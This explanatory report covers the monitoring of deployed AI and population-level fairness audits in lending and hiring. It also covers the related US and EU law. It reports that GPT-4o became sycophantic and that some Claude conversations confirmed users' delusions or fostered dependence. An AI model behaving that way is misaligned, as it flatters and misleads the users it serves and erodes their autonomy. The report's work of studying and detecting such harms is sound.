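OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to block releases on the basis of qualitative warnings even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

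### Degraded quality that was hard to measure

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has twice reported problems that its tests initially missed. In the earlier case, the company attributed poor responses between August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs, according to Willison's blog post *Anthropic*. Its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to individual conversations. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September.

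The later case involved Claude Code, a tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three separate changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it tried to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
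- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its messages short. This instruction, combined with others, made the model worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither internal use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

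An average can hide a serious fault that affects few people. If a bug cuts the success rate from 80 to 60 percent in 5 percent of sessions, the overall rate falls by only one point. An analyst who looked at those sessions separately would see the drop, but would first need to know which ones to look at.

Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online made it possible to find and fix the problems. Engineers can rerun such examples to look for the cause. Aggregate testing also helped. Anthropic removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the instruction about length had caused a 3 percent drop.

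### Usage patterns across 1.5 million conversations

Some harms are too rare to measure by reading conversations at random. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that Claude might disempower its users, defined as leading them to believe false things, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Most transcripts don't show what happened to the user afterwards, so the study mainly measured the potential for harm.

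The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One language model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as routine technical work, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The population-level result is therefore made up of a model's judgements about single conversations, and it covers more conversations than human reviewers could have rated.

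Sharma and colleagues found that the most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Someone who read 100 conversations at random would have about a 7 percent chance of seeing one. Suppose the rate had doubled from 0.04 to 0.08 percent in a year. Someone who read 1,000 conversations each year would expect to find 0.4 cases in the first year and 0.8 in the second, far too few to notice the change. Yet at a rate of 0.076 percent, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases daily.

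Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the analysis of change over time used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025. The timing roughly matched the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase took several months, so a new model's release could not fully explain it.

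Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause of the increase. Conversations about high-risk subjects such as relationships became more common, but the rate of worrying conversations also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Different kinds of users may also have started giving ratings. For instance, if better models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will complain about those mistakes, and worrying conversations will make up a larger share of the feedback even if their number stays the same.

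Users gave a thumbs-up to the flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general. A company that investigated only complaints would therefore tend to miss them, as OpenAI's user tests missed sycophancy. The study itself examined each conversation in isolation, so it could not track a person who became a little more dependent on the chatbot every week.

### Official work on monitoring

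In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review of these difficulties based on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists drift detection as a barrier, along with the cost of tracking systems over long periods and the shortage of reliable correct answers for checking a system's outputs. Those answers often arrive late or not at all, as with loan repayments.

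Workshop participants also wanted guidance on setting a baseline and deciding how large a change from it should trigger action. In the lending example, the baseline and the limit determined whether the lender learned of the decline in month 7, month 10 or much later. The review leaves open how often to monitor, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Companies may have to answer such questions themselves even where the law requires monitoring after sale, as the EU's AI Act will for high-risk systems.

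Reports of individual incidents are a common alternative to continuous measurement. Rao and colleagues quote a warning by Paeth and others that a harm may affect thousands of people and be "potentially unobservable at the individual level". They also cite Dai and others, who argue that individual experiences should be an integral part of evaluation after release. Dai and others add that people may not report a problem if reporting takes too much effort or if they don't know they can.

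## How do population-level audits work, and what do they miss?

A population-level audit can find a problem that nobody has noticed or reported. An auditor collects many decisions, compares how groups fared, and checks whether chance or legitimate factors could explain any difference. The auditor's choices at each step can hide a disparity or create a false one. Even a careful audit of one firm misses some failures, including those that arise only when several firms refuse the same people.

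### Choosing which decisions to compare

The auditor has to define the decision and the pool of people it applied to. A lender's pool might include everyone who started an application or only those who finished one. If an online form discourages one group from finishing, an audit of only finished applications will miss the problem.

Combining different jobs in one pool can also hide disparities. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million real job applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The vendor's models then recommended some applicants for each position, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

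Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of these rates, 0.90, passes the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 had a ratio below 0.80 and a gap too large to attribute to chance. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants were for these positions.

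Suppose a vendor recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses. Its overall recommendation rates for men and women could still match, so an audit that combines the jobs could miss the disparity. US guidelines treat each job separately, but the official example for New York City's law on hiring audits appears to merge data from a vendor's different clients.

Pooling can also create a gap that reverses within each part of the pool, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. The best-known example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. These are the figures for two of its largest departments:

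| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| Department F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| Both together | 534 of 1,198 (45%) | 113 of 449 (25%) |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in each department but at a lower rate overall, because most of the men had applied to the department that admitted most applicants and most of the women to the one that rejected nearly everyone.

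The separate rates show that neither department favoured men, but the university as a whole might still have been unfair to women if it offered too few places in the subjects they chose. So the right pool depends on whether the auditor is investigating a department or the university.

### Estimating who belongs to which group

American lenders generally lack data on applicants' race except for mortgages, so they estimate it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. For each race r, it calculates:

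P(r given surname and area) = P(r) × P(surname given r) × P(area given r) ÷ total

The total is the sum of the same product over all races, so the probabilities add up to 1. The formula assumes that, within each race, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

Suppose everyone is either Black or White, and a surname is twice as common among Black people as among White people. In a neighbourhood that is 20 percent Black, the relative weights are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for Black people and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for White people, so someone with this name has a 33 percent chance of being Black. In a neighbourhood that is 60 percent Black, the chance is 75 percent.

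The address matters less when the surname is distinctive. In an example from *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a person named Diaz has an 81 percent chance of being Hispanic if they live in one ZIP code and a 78 percent chance if they live in another.

*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG's overall accuracy is often in the low-to-mid 80 percent range, but its errors are systematic. It often misclassifies minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as White. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) reports that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their rarer surnames.

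Surnames are a weak guide to whether an American is Black, because Black and White Americans share many of them. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this problem in small-business lending. Among borrowers who had stated their own race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) made more than two errors about who was Black for every Black borrower it correctly identified.

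The researchers then examined applications on an online loan marketplace, using a model and human checks to classify applicants' race from profile photographs. By this measure, lenders approved Black applicants 2.3 percentage points less often than others. With BISG, the gap appeared to be only 1.3 points.

The way an auditor uses the estimated probabilities also matters. In town 1 from the earlier example, the lender approved 60 percent of group A and 42 percent of group B. Suppose half of the 2,000 applicants have surnames that give them a 75 percent chance of belonging to group A, and the other half have surnames that give them a 25 percent chance. If surnames are otherwise unrelated to approval, the lender approves 55.5 percent of the first half and 46.5 percent of the other. An auditor who knows only the surnames could reach any of these results:

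| Method | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real group labels | 60% | 42% | 18 points | 0.70 |
| Put each applicant in the likelier group | 55.5% | 46.5% | 9 points | 0.84 |
| Count each applicant as part A and part B | 53.25% | 48.75% | 4.5 points | 0.92 |
| Regress approvals on the probabilities | 60% | 42% | 18 points | 0.70 |

Assigning each applicant to their more likely group puts 250 people from each group into the other, which shrinks the gap. Counting each applicant partly in each group shrinks it further. The lender would pass the four-fifths rule under both methods. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) warns that common methods often understate disparities in this way, even when the predictions of race are broadly accurate.

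Regression recovers the true gap by scaling up the observed gap. A 50-point difference in the probability of belonging to group A goes with a 9-point difference in approval rates, so the 100-point difference between people certain to be in B and people certain to be in A corresponds to an 18-point difference in approval rates.

The regression works only if people in the same group have the same chance of approval whatever their surname or address. Addresses often break this condition because people in richer areas tend to be better credit risks. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) therefore proposes using surnames alone and accounting for income when estimating race. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, the typical error in the Black–White adverse impact ratio was 2.2 percentage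 points with this approach, compared with 10.6 with fractional counting and standard estimates of race. Fisher and colleagues work at Stratyfy, which has a commercial interest in such methods.

### Testing whether the gap could be chance

A lender that treats two groups identically will still rarely approve exactly the same share of each. The auditor therefore compares the gap with the amount of random variation to expect:

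z = (s_A − s_B) ÷ √[p(1 − p) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here s is a group's selection rate, n is its number of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. In town 1, p is 0.51 and the denominator is about 0.0224, so z is 0.18 ÷ 0.0224, or about 8, which practically rules out chance. By convention, a z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant, because chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only 5 percent of the time.

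The same gap can be inconclusive in a smaller sample. If the lender had approved 30 of 50 people in group A and 21 of 50 in group B, the rates would still be 60 and 42 percent, but z would be only 1.8.

An auditor can work out in advance how many people a test needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between approval rates of 50 and 46 percent, each group must contain about:

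(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.46 × 0.54) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 2,400 people

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Since the formula divides by the square of the gap, finding a gap half as large takes about four times as many people.

Very large samples create the opposite problem. With 500,000 people in each group, approval rates of 50 and 49.7 percent would differ significantly, though few people would consider the gap important. Under the US employment guidance that Bommasani and colleagues applied, adverse impact therefore requires both a significant gap and a ratio of approval rates below 0.80. A difference between 50 and 46 percent would not count, however large the sample, because the ratio is 0.92.

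Testing many positions also produces false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 positions before correcting for this, and in 82 after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 percent.

### Small groups and combinations of groups

An audit that tests race and sex separately can miss people who face a disadvantage because of both. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups:

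| | Women approved | Men approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A lender could approve exactly half of Black applicants, White applicants, women and men. An auditor who checked race and sex separately would find no gap, even if Black women and White men got loans less than half as often as Black men and White women.

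An audit could test every combination of attributes, but the samples soon become too small. Suppose Black women over 45 make up 2 percent of a lender's applicants. If the lender approves 46 percent of them and 50 percent of everyone else, detecting the difference would require more than 1,200 of these women, and so more than 60,000 applications, which a small lender might never receive.

### Adjusting for legitimate factors

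A gap in approval rates may reflect real differences in creditworthiness, so auditors often use regression to compare people with similar financial records. The New York regulator did this in the Apple Card investigation. The result depends on which factors the auditor includes.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) explains that auditors who leave out information the lender used may mistake a difference in risk for discrimination, or the reverse. Online lenders can use thousands of variables, and outsiders rarely see them all. But if the lender's model does not use race and auditors adjust for every variable it does use, they will find that race has no effect, just as adjusting for credit history hides the gap in town 1.

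### Comparing predictions with what happened

Once borrowers have had time to repay, an auditor can check whether the lender judged each group's risk correctly. Coots and colleagues did this for about 79,000 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. They compared the yearly return the lender earned from each group. Interest rates should compensate for risk, so a lender that prices loans accurately should earn similar returns from every group. Comparing default rates can mislead, because groups can differ in risk even when a lender applies one standard.

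The platform earned 7.7 percent on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 percent on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1 percent on loans to women and 8.3 percent on loans to men. These returns suggest that the platform charged women too much for their actual risk and gave Black borrowers and men relatively favourable terms.

The platform earned less from Black borrowers and men, even though it considered them riskier and aimed for higher returns from them. A deliberate choice to accept lower returns from safer borrowers would therefore not explain these results. Coots and colleagues trained their own risk model on the platform's variables because the platform withheld its risk scores. This model also overestimated the risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers.

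Adding race and gender to the model could correct both errors, but the law does not allow lenders to do this. It would also raise Black borrowers' predicted risk, which many people would not consider fairer. The main analysis covers only loans that the platform made, so it cannot show whether the platform wrongly refused other applicants. It also relies on race and gender data that the platform estimated from borrowers' names and addresses.

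Measures of fairness can conflict even when a lender makes no mistakes. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another would repay, and the lender approves exactly those people. Its error rate is zero in both groups, but its adverse impact ratio is 0.71. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to refuse people who would repay or approve people who would default. Statistics can show the size of this trade-off, but someone still has to decide which measure takes priority.

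### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If an audit finds a disparity, the lender can look for another model that predicts repayment about as well but has a smaller disparity. In a thorough search, the lender trains thousands of candidates with different inputs and settings, discards those that lose too much accuracy, and picks the remaining one with the smallest disparity.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people who work on discrimination testing in US lending, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. A few described searches of this kind that allowed a 1 or 2 percent difference in performance. Most instead said they remove one input at a time and retrain the model, which several considered ineffective for complex models. FinRegLab's tests of dropping features, described earlier, support that view.

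Some firms would not accept any loss of performance. One participant had heard modelling teams argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another pointed out that firms might let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent through drift before retraining it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

Separating teams made the search harder. Many firms kept demographic data away from the people who built models, so that nobody could use race as an input. In some firms, they could not see the audit results either. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it.

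### What lenders test in practice

Every participant from a lender covered by fair-lending law described a unit responsible for compliance. Many said their firms rate each model by how directly it affects customers, then test the riskiest ones most thoroughly.

Firms commonly review a model's inputs before they measure outcomes. Some firms sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, based on how clearly each relates to creditworthiness and how strongly it correlates with a protected characteristic. This kind of review can miss a disparity, just as reading the reasons in a refusal letter can. Credit history would probably go on the green list in both example towns, although the lender's rule produces a disparity in only one.

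Models that set prices or approve loans usually go through statistical tests, including adverse impact ratios, but practice varies widely. One engineer doubted that any two institutions they had seen tested for bias and searched for alternatives in exactly the same way. Some firms examine only race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics. One firm compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates and considers the model low-risk if it does not widen the differences between groups. Another often skips statistical tests for models that use ordinary credit data, partly because its staff don't know what they would change.

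Participants said routine supervision was the main reason firms did this work. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." Regulators such as the CFPB can examine a lender without a complaint or any suspicion of discrimination. The federal agency that enforces employment law, by contrast, relies almost entirely on people who believe they have suffered discrimination to come forward. A refused applicant in town 1 would have no reason to come forward, because she could not see the gap.

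Supervision did not guarantee that lenders reduced the disparities they found. Executives could reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk, and some teams focused on producing documents that would satisfy an examiner. Examinations are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge them. Regulators can also withdraw their scrutiny. The interviews took place before the CFPB changed its position on disparate impact.

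The sample included nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and people who work in compliance may describe their employers favourably. But many participants criticised their own firms, which makes their accounts more credible than official policies would be.

### When auditors cannot get the data

Outside auditors often have to accept whatever data a firm offers. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending and another that predicts health-insurance coverage. They compared three kinds of access: summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them.

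The simulated auditors only had to measure differences between groups, which is one of the simplest tasks in an audit. Yet their measurements could become much less accurate when the firm reduced or anonymised the individual records to protect privacy. Zaccour and colleagues warn that firms could share poor data to appear cooperative while concealing disparities.

Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its records and could not veto their findings, but only 40 percent of applicants had stated their race, so the researchers expect that they missed some adverse impact. They also worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

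### What an audit cannot tell a refused applicant

Bommasani and colleagues calculated that, in the positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants would have succeeded if the models had recommended them at the same rate as those from the most favoured group. The calculation does not identify those applications among the roughly 40,000 that Black applicants submitted for these positions. A rejected applicant who read the study would not know whether she was affected and would have no fact about her own case to dispute, whereas an explanation of her result might give her one.

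Errors can also cancel out, as they did when the lender in town 2 mixed up two applicants' files. If a software fault mixed up 50 such pairs in each group, the lender would wrongly refuse 100 people without changing the adverse impact ratio. If the groups had equal numbers of creditworthy people, the difference between their true positive rates would stay the same too. An auditor would have to check overall accuracy to suspect a fault, and would need the individual files to find out who was wrongly refused.

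### When every firm refuses the same people

An audit of one firm also cannot show whether other firms refuse the same people. If the earlier example had ten lenders instead of five, a shared model would raise the proportion of applicants refused by every lender from about one in 10 million to one in five. Each lender's adverse impact ratio could stay the same.

Researchers call the use of the same or similar algorithms by many firms "algorithmic monoculture". Three recent studies measured how often applicants fail everywhere. The last column shows how often this would happen if each decision were independent:

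| Study and setting | Applicants who failed | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, real applications | At all 4 positions | 10% | 3% |
| Bommasani and colleagues, real applications | At all 10 positions | 4% | 0.02% |
| Kim and colleagues, simulated firms | At all 20 firms | About 20% | 0.3% |
| Bone and colleagues, models before post-training | With at least 9 of 10 models | 5.6% | 1% |
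| Bone and colleagues, models after post-training | With at least 9 of 10 models | 17.3% | 1% |

For the real applications, the last column assumes that every position had the average rejection rate of 42 percent. This may exaggerate the difference, because people who apply for many jobs may choose more selective ones. But Bommasani and colleagues also used each position's actual rejection rate, and applicants were still rejected everywhere they applied more often than they would be if the decisions were independent.

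One cause is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so models at different employers evaluated the same data. Another is that some employers shared a model, though few applicants applied to more than one of them. When the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant succeeded with at least 52, so anyone who applied widely enough would eventually have got through. But to reduce the chance of total rejection below 0.1 percent, applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 related positions, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

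For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants who failed everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. This supports the idea that a shared vendor makes rejections more alike, but the comparison is imperfect because the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent employers should often agree about them. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they could not tell how much of the agreement was justified.

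Choosing different suppliers may not prevent the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

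Kim and colleagues simulated firms that used language models to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about a fifth of applicants got no interview at any of them. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines which groups of job candidates nearly every language model rejects. The researchers tested ten models from ten developers on vacancies in 76 occupations. Each model chose between two candidates, and the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. They counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

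They ran every test on two versions of each model: the base version, which has learned only to predict text, and the version after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give better answers. After post-training, the models' decisions depended more on how well candidates' skills and experience matched the job, and the models agreed with each other more. That agreement was the main reason exclusion rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent.

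After post-training, the models excluded an average of 20.1 percent of older candidates and 14.5 percent of younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent. An audit of any one model could have found its bias against older candidates, which ranged from 1 to 13 percentage points across the models, but not how often the other nine rejected the same people. The candidates were short synthetic profiles and the models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the exact rates may not apply to hiring with full résumés and the most capable models.

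Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. If 90 firms each hire one person from 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When a firm's first choice takes another job, the firm moves down its list, so a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when it comes from a single algorithm.

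Market simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of this argument. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, on average, if all the firms used the same model. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, but about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

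However, counting the people without jobs at one moment does not show whether the same people stay unemployed for longer, a harm that Bommasani and colleagues emphasise. The argument also depends on a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hire everyone above a fixed score, a shared algorithm will leave more people without a job. Consumer lending often resembles that case, because a lender with a fixed cutoff does not approve a weaker applicant just because a stronger one borrowed elsewhere.

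To measure such exclusion, an auditor needs records that link each person's applications across firms. Individual lenders don't have them, and the reports that US employers send to the government contain only anonymous totals. A vendor that serves many firms may have such records, as pymetrics did. An applicant refused by ten lenders knows about all ten decisions, but she could not learn from the refusal letters, even if they were accurate, how many other people all ten lenders had refused.

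## Which laws require explanations, and which require population statistics?

If ten American lenders refuse a woman a credit card, she has a right to reasons from each, but no right to see how often any of them approves women. Most laws on automated decisions either give individuals an explanation of one decision or deal with the results of many, and few do both. Under laws that deal with many decisions, the figures usually go to a regulator, a court or the public.

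The table compares the main laws in the United States and the European Union. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets safety and fairness duties for AI systems, the strictest of which apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and consumer credit.

| Law | Who receives what | One decision or many | Who can act on it |
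|---|---|---|---|
| US adverse action notices | Refused applicants receive the principal reasons | One | The applicant, regulators |
| US effects test for credit (in the federal regulation until July 2026) | Regulators and courts could examine a lender's results by group | Many | Regulators, applicants who sued |
| US Fair Housing Act (home loans) | Regulators and courts can examine a lender's results by group | Many | Regulators, applicants who sue |
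| US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act | The public receives records of mortgage applications, including race and outcome | Many | Regulators, and anyone able to analyse the data |
| GDPR right of access | People receive information about the logic of automated decisions about them | One | The person, data protection authorities, courts |
| AI Act right to explanation | People receive the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it | One | The person, national authorities |
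| AI Act data and monitoring duties | Authorities can obtain a developer's tests and monitoring records | Many | National authorities |
| New York City's Local Law 144 (hiring) | The public receives selection rates and impact ratios | Many | The city's consumer agency |
| US employment discrimination law | Regulators and courts can examine an employer's results by group | Many | Regulators, applicants who sue |

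### The American duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex, race, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements it through Regulation B, which requires lenders to send adverse action notices. A lender that refuses a complete application must notify the applicant within 30 days. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of her right to request them.

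The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a notice when a firm turns someone down because of information in a credit report or background check. *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, published by Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that this duty extends to insurance and employment. The notice names the agency that supplied the report and explains how to dispute mistakes in it. It is therefore well suited to catching factual errors, the kind people caught most often in the FCA's experiment.

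The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026 but kept the duty to give reasons. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group for borrowers, lists adverse action notices among the unchanged provisions.

The CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on how the duty applies to AI. It had issued *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) to explain what lenders must do when they base decisions on complex algorithms. A second circular, in 2023, covered the checklists of standard reasons that many lenders use. According to guidance reproduced by Compliance Alliance, a lender breaks the law if its stated reasons are "overly broad, vague" or otherwise fail to inform the applicant. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would not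 be a specific enough reason.

The CFPB withdrew 67 documents on 12 May 2025, including both circulars (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). NCLC (2025) argues that lawyers can still use many of these documents in court.

Even after the withdrawal, a lender using a 500-variable AI model must give specific reasons, because the duty comes from the statute and Regulation B. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* describes a CFPB circular under which lenders cannot excuse a poor notice by calling their model proprietary or "uninterpretable". In 2025, lenders lost detailed official advice about how specific a reason must be, so they and the courts have more room to disagree about it.

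### The effects test

Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised claims based on a lender's results. Under the "effects test", a lender could break the law through a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need. That defence failed if another practice could reasonably meet the need just as well with less disparity.

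An applicant in town 1 could have started by citing the adverse impact ratio of 0.70. The lender would have replied that people with five years of credit history are more likely to repay. The applicant might then have shown that counting rent payments would predict repayment equally well and narrow the gap. Each argument depends on data about many applicants, which a refusal letter would not include.

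The test came from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer whose hiring requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had not been shown to relate to the job. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the credit rules, adopted the test for lending in 1977. It relied on reports by congressional committees, one of which wrote that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices.

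### Why the CFPB removed it

The CFPB's new rule, published on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. Neutral criteria can still break the law if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. Under federal credit law, the five-year rule in town 1 would therefore be unlawful only if the lender had chosen or applied it to favour one group over the other.

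The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the change mainly on the wording of the statute. ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other protected characteristics. Other civil rights statutes also refer to an action's consequences. Employment law covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court called the housing phrase centrally important when it held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB found no such phrase in ECOA and concluded that Congress had not authorised disparate impact claims under it.

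Opponents have a good counterexample in the same case, where the Supreme Court held that disparate impact claims are also available under a section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans. Like ECOA, that section prohibits discrimination without mentioning effects.

The CFPB bases its answer on each statute's exemptions. The housing statute has an exemption that lets property appraisers consider factors other than race, such as local schools. This exemption would be pointless if the statute covered only deliberate discrimination, so it implies that Congress expected claims about effects. ECOA's exemptions instead let lenders ask about an applicant's age or marital status in certain circumstances, which might otherwise count as disparate treatment. The CFPB therefore sees nothing in ECOA that presupposes claims about effects.

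Opponents also point to ECOA's punitive damages provision, which tells courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. That seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that the phrase could refer to degrees of intention, such as acting on purpose or recklessly. Opponents also note that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, three years before Congress put them in ECOA.

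Earlier court decisions do not settle whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more courts assumed it without deciding. The CFPB dismisses these rulings because none of the courts closely analysed the statute's wording.

Courts no longer have to defer to the CFPB on this question, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading.

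### Do impact rules push lenders to consider race?

The CFPB also makes a policy argument that many lenders share. A lender that could be liable for a racial gap has to measure its results by race and may change its policies in response. The CFPB believes this encourages lenders to balance outcomes between groups, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection may forbid a government from requiring. It quotes Justice Scalia, who wrote that the impact provisions in employment law "place a racial thumb on the scales". It also worries that lenders will avoid new policies that would expand credit overall, in case one group benefits less than another.

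Suppose the lender in town 1 tests a second rule, which counts rent payments as well as credit history. The new rule predicts repayment just as well and raises the adverse impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.85. If the lender adopts the rule because it raises the ratio, race has influenced the choice of rule, and critics of impact liability object to that influence. Supporters see no unequal treatment, because the rule treats every applicant alike and nobody's race affects her own score.

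The objection is stronger if a lender sacrifices accuracy to narrow a gap, because some applicants would then be denied loans they would have received under the more accurate rule. Opponents of the CFPB's change reply that lenders, unlike universities, do not have a fixed number of places to fill, so approving one applicant does not require refusing another. They also note that the CFPB's proposal gave no example of a lender that had considered race to avoid liability. *The Fair Lending Model* reports that some compliance staff said their firms would not accept any loss of accuracy to reduce a disparity, which suggests that the pressure on those firms was weak.

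The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it. Consumer groups and state attorneys general argued that impact claims matter most for automated lending, because intent is hard to prove when a model makes the decision. A model trained to predict repayment has no motive, and its developers may not know which of its hundreds of variables act as proxies. The CFPB replied that impact liability could burden AI developers and prevent them from expanding access to credit. It added that policy arguments cannot justify such claims if the statute does not allow them.

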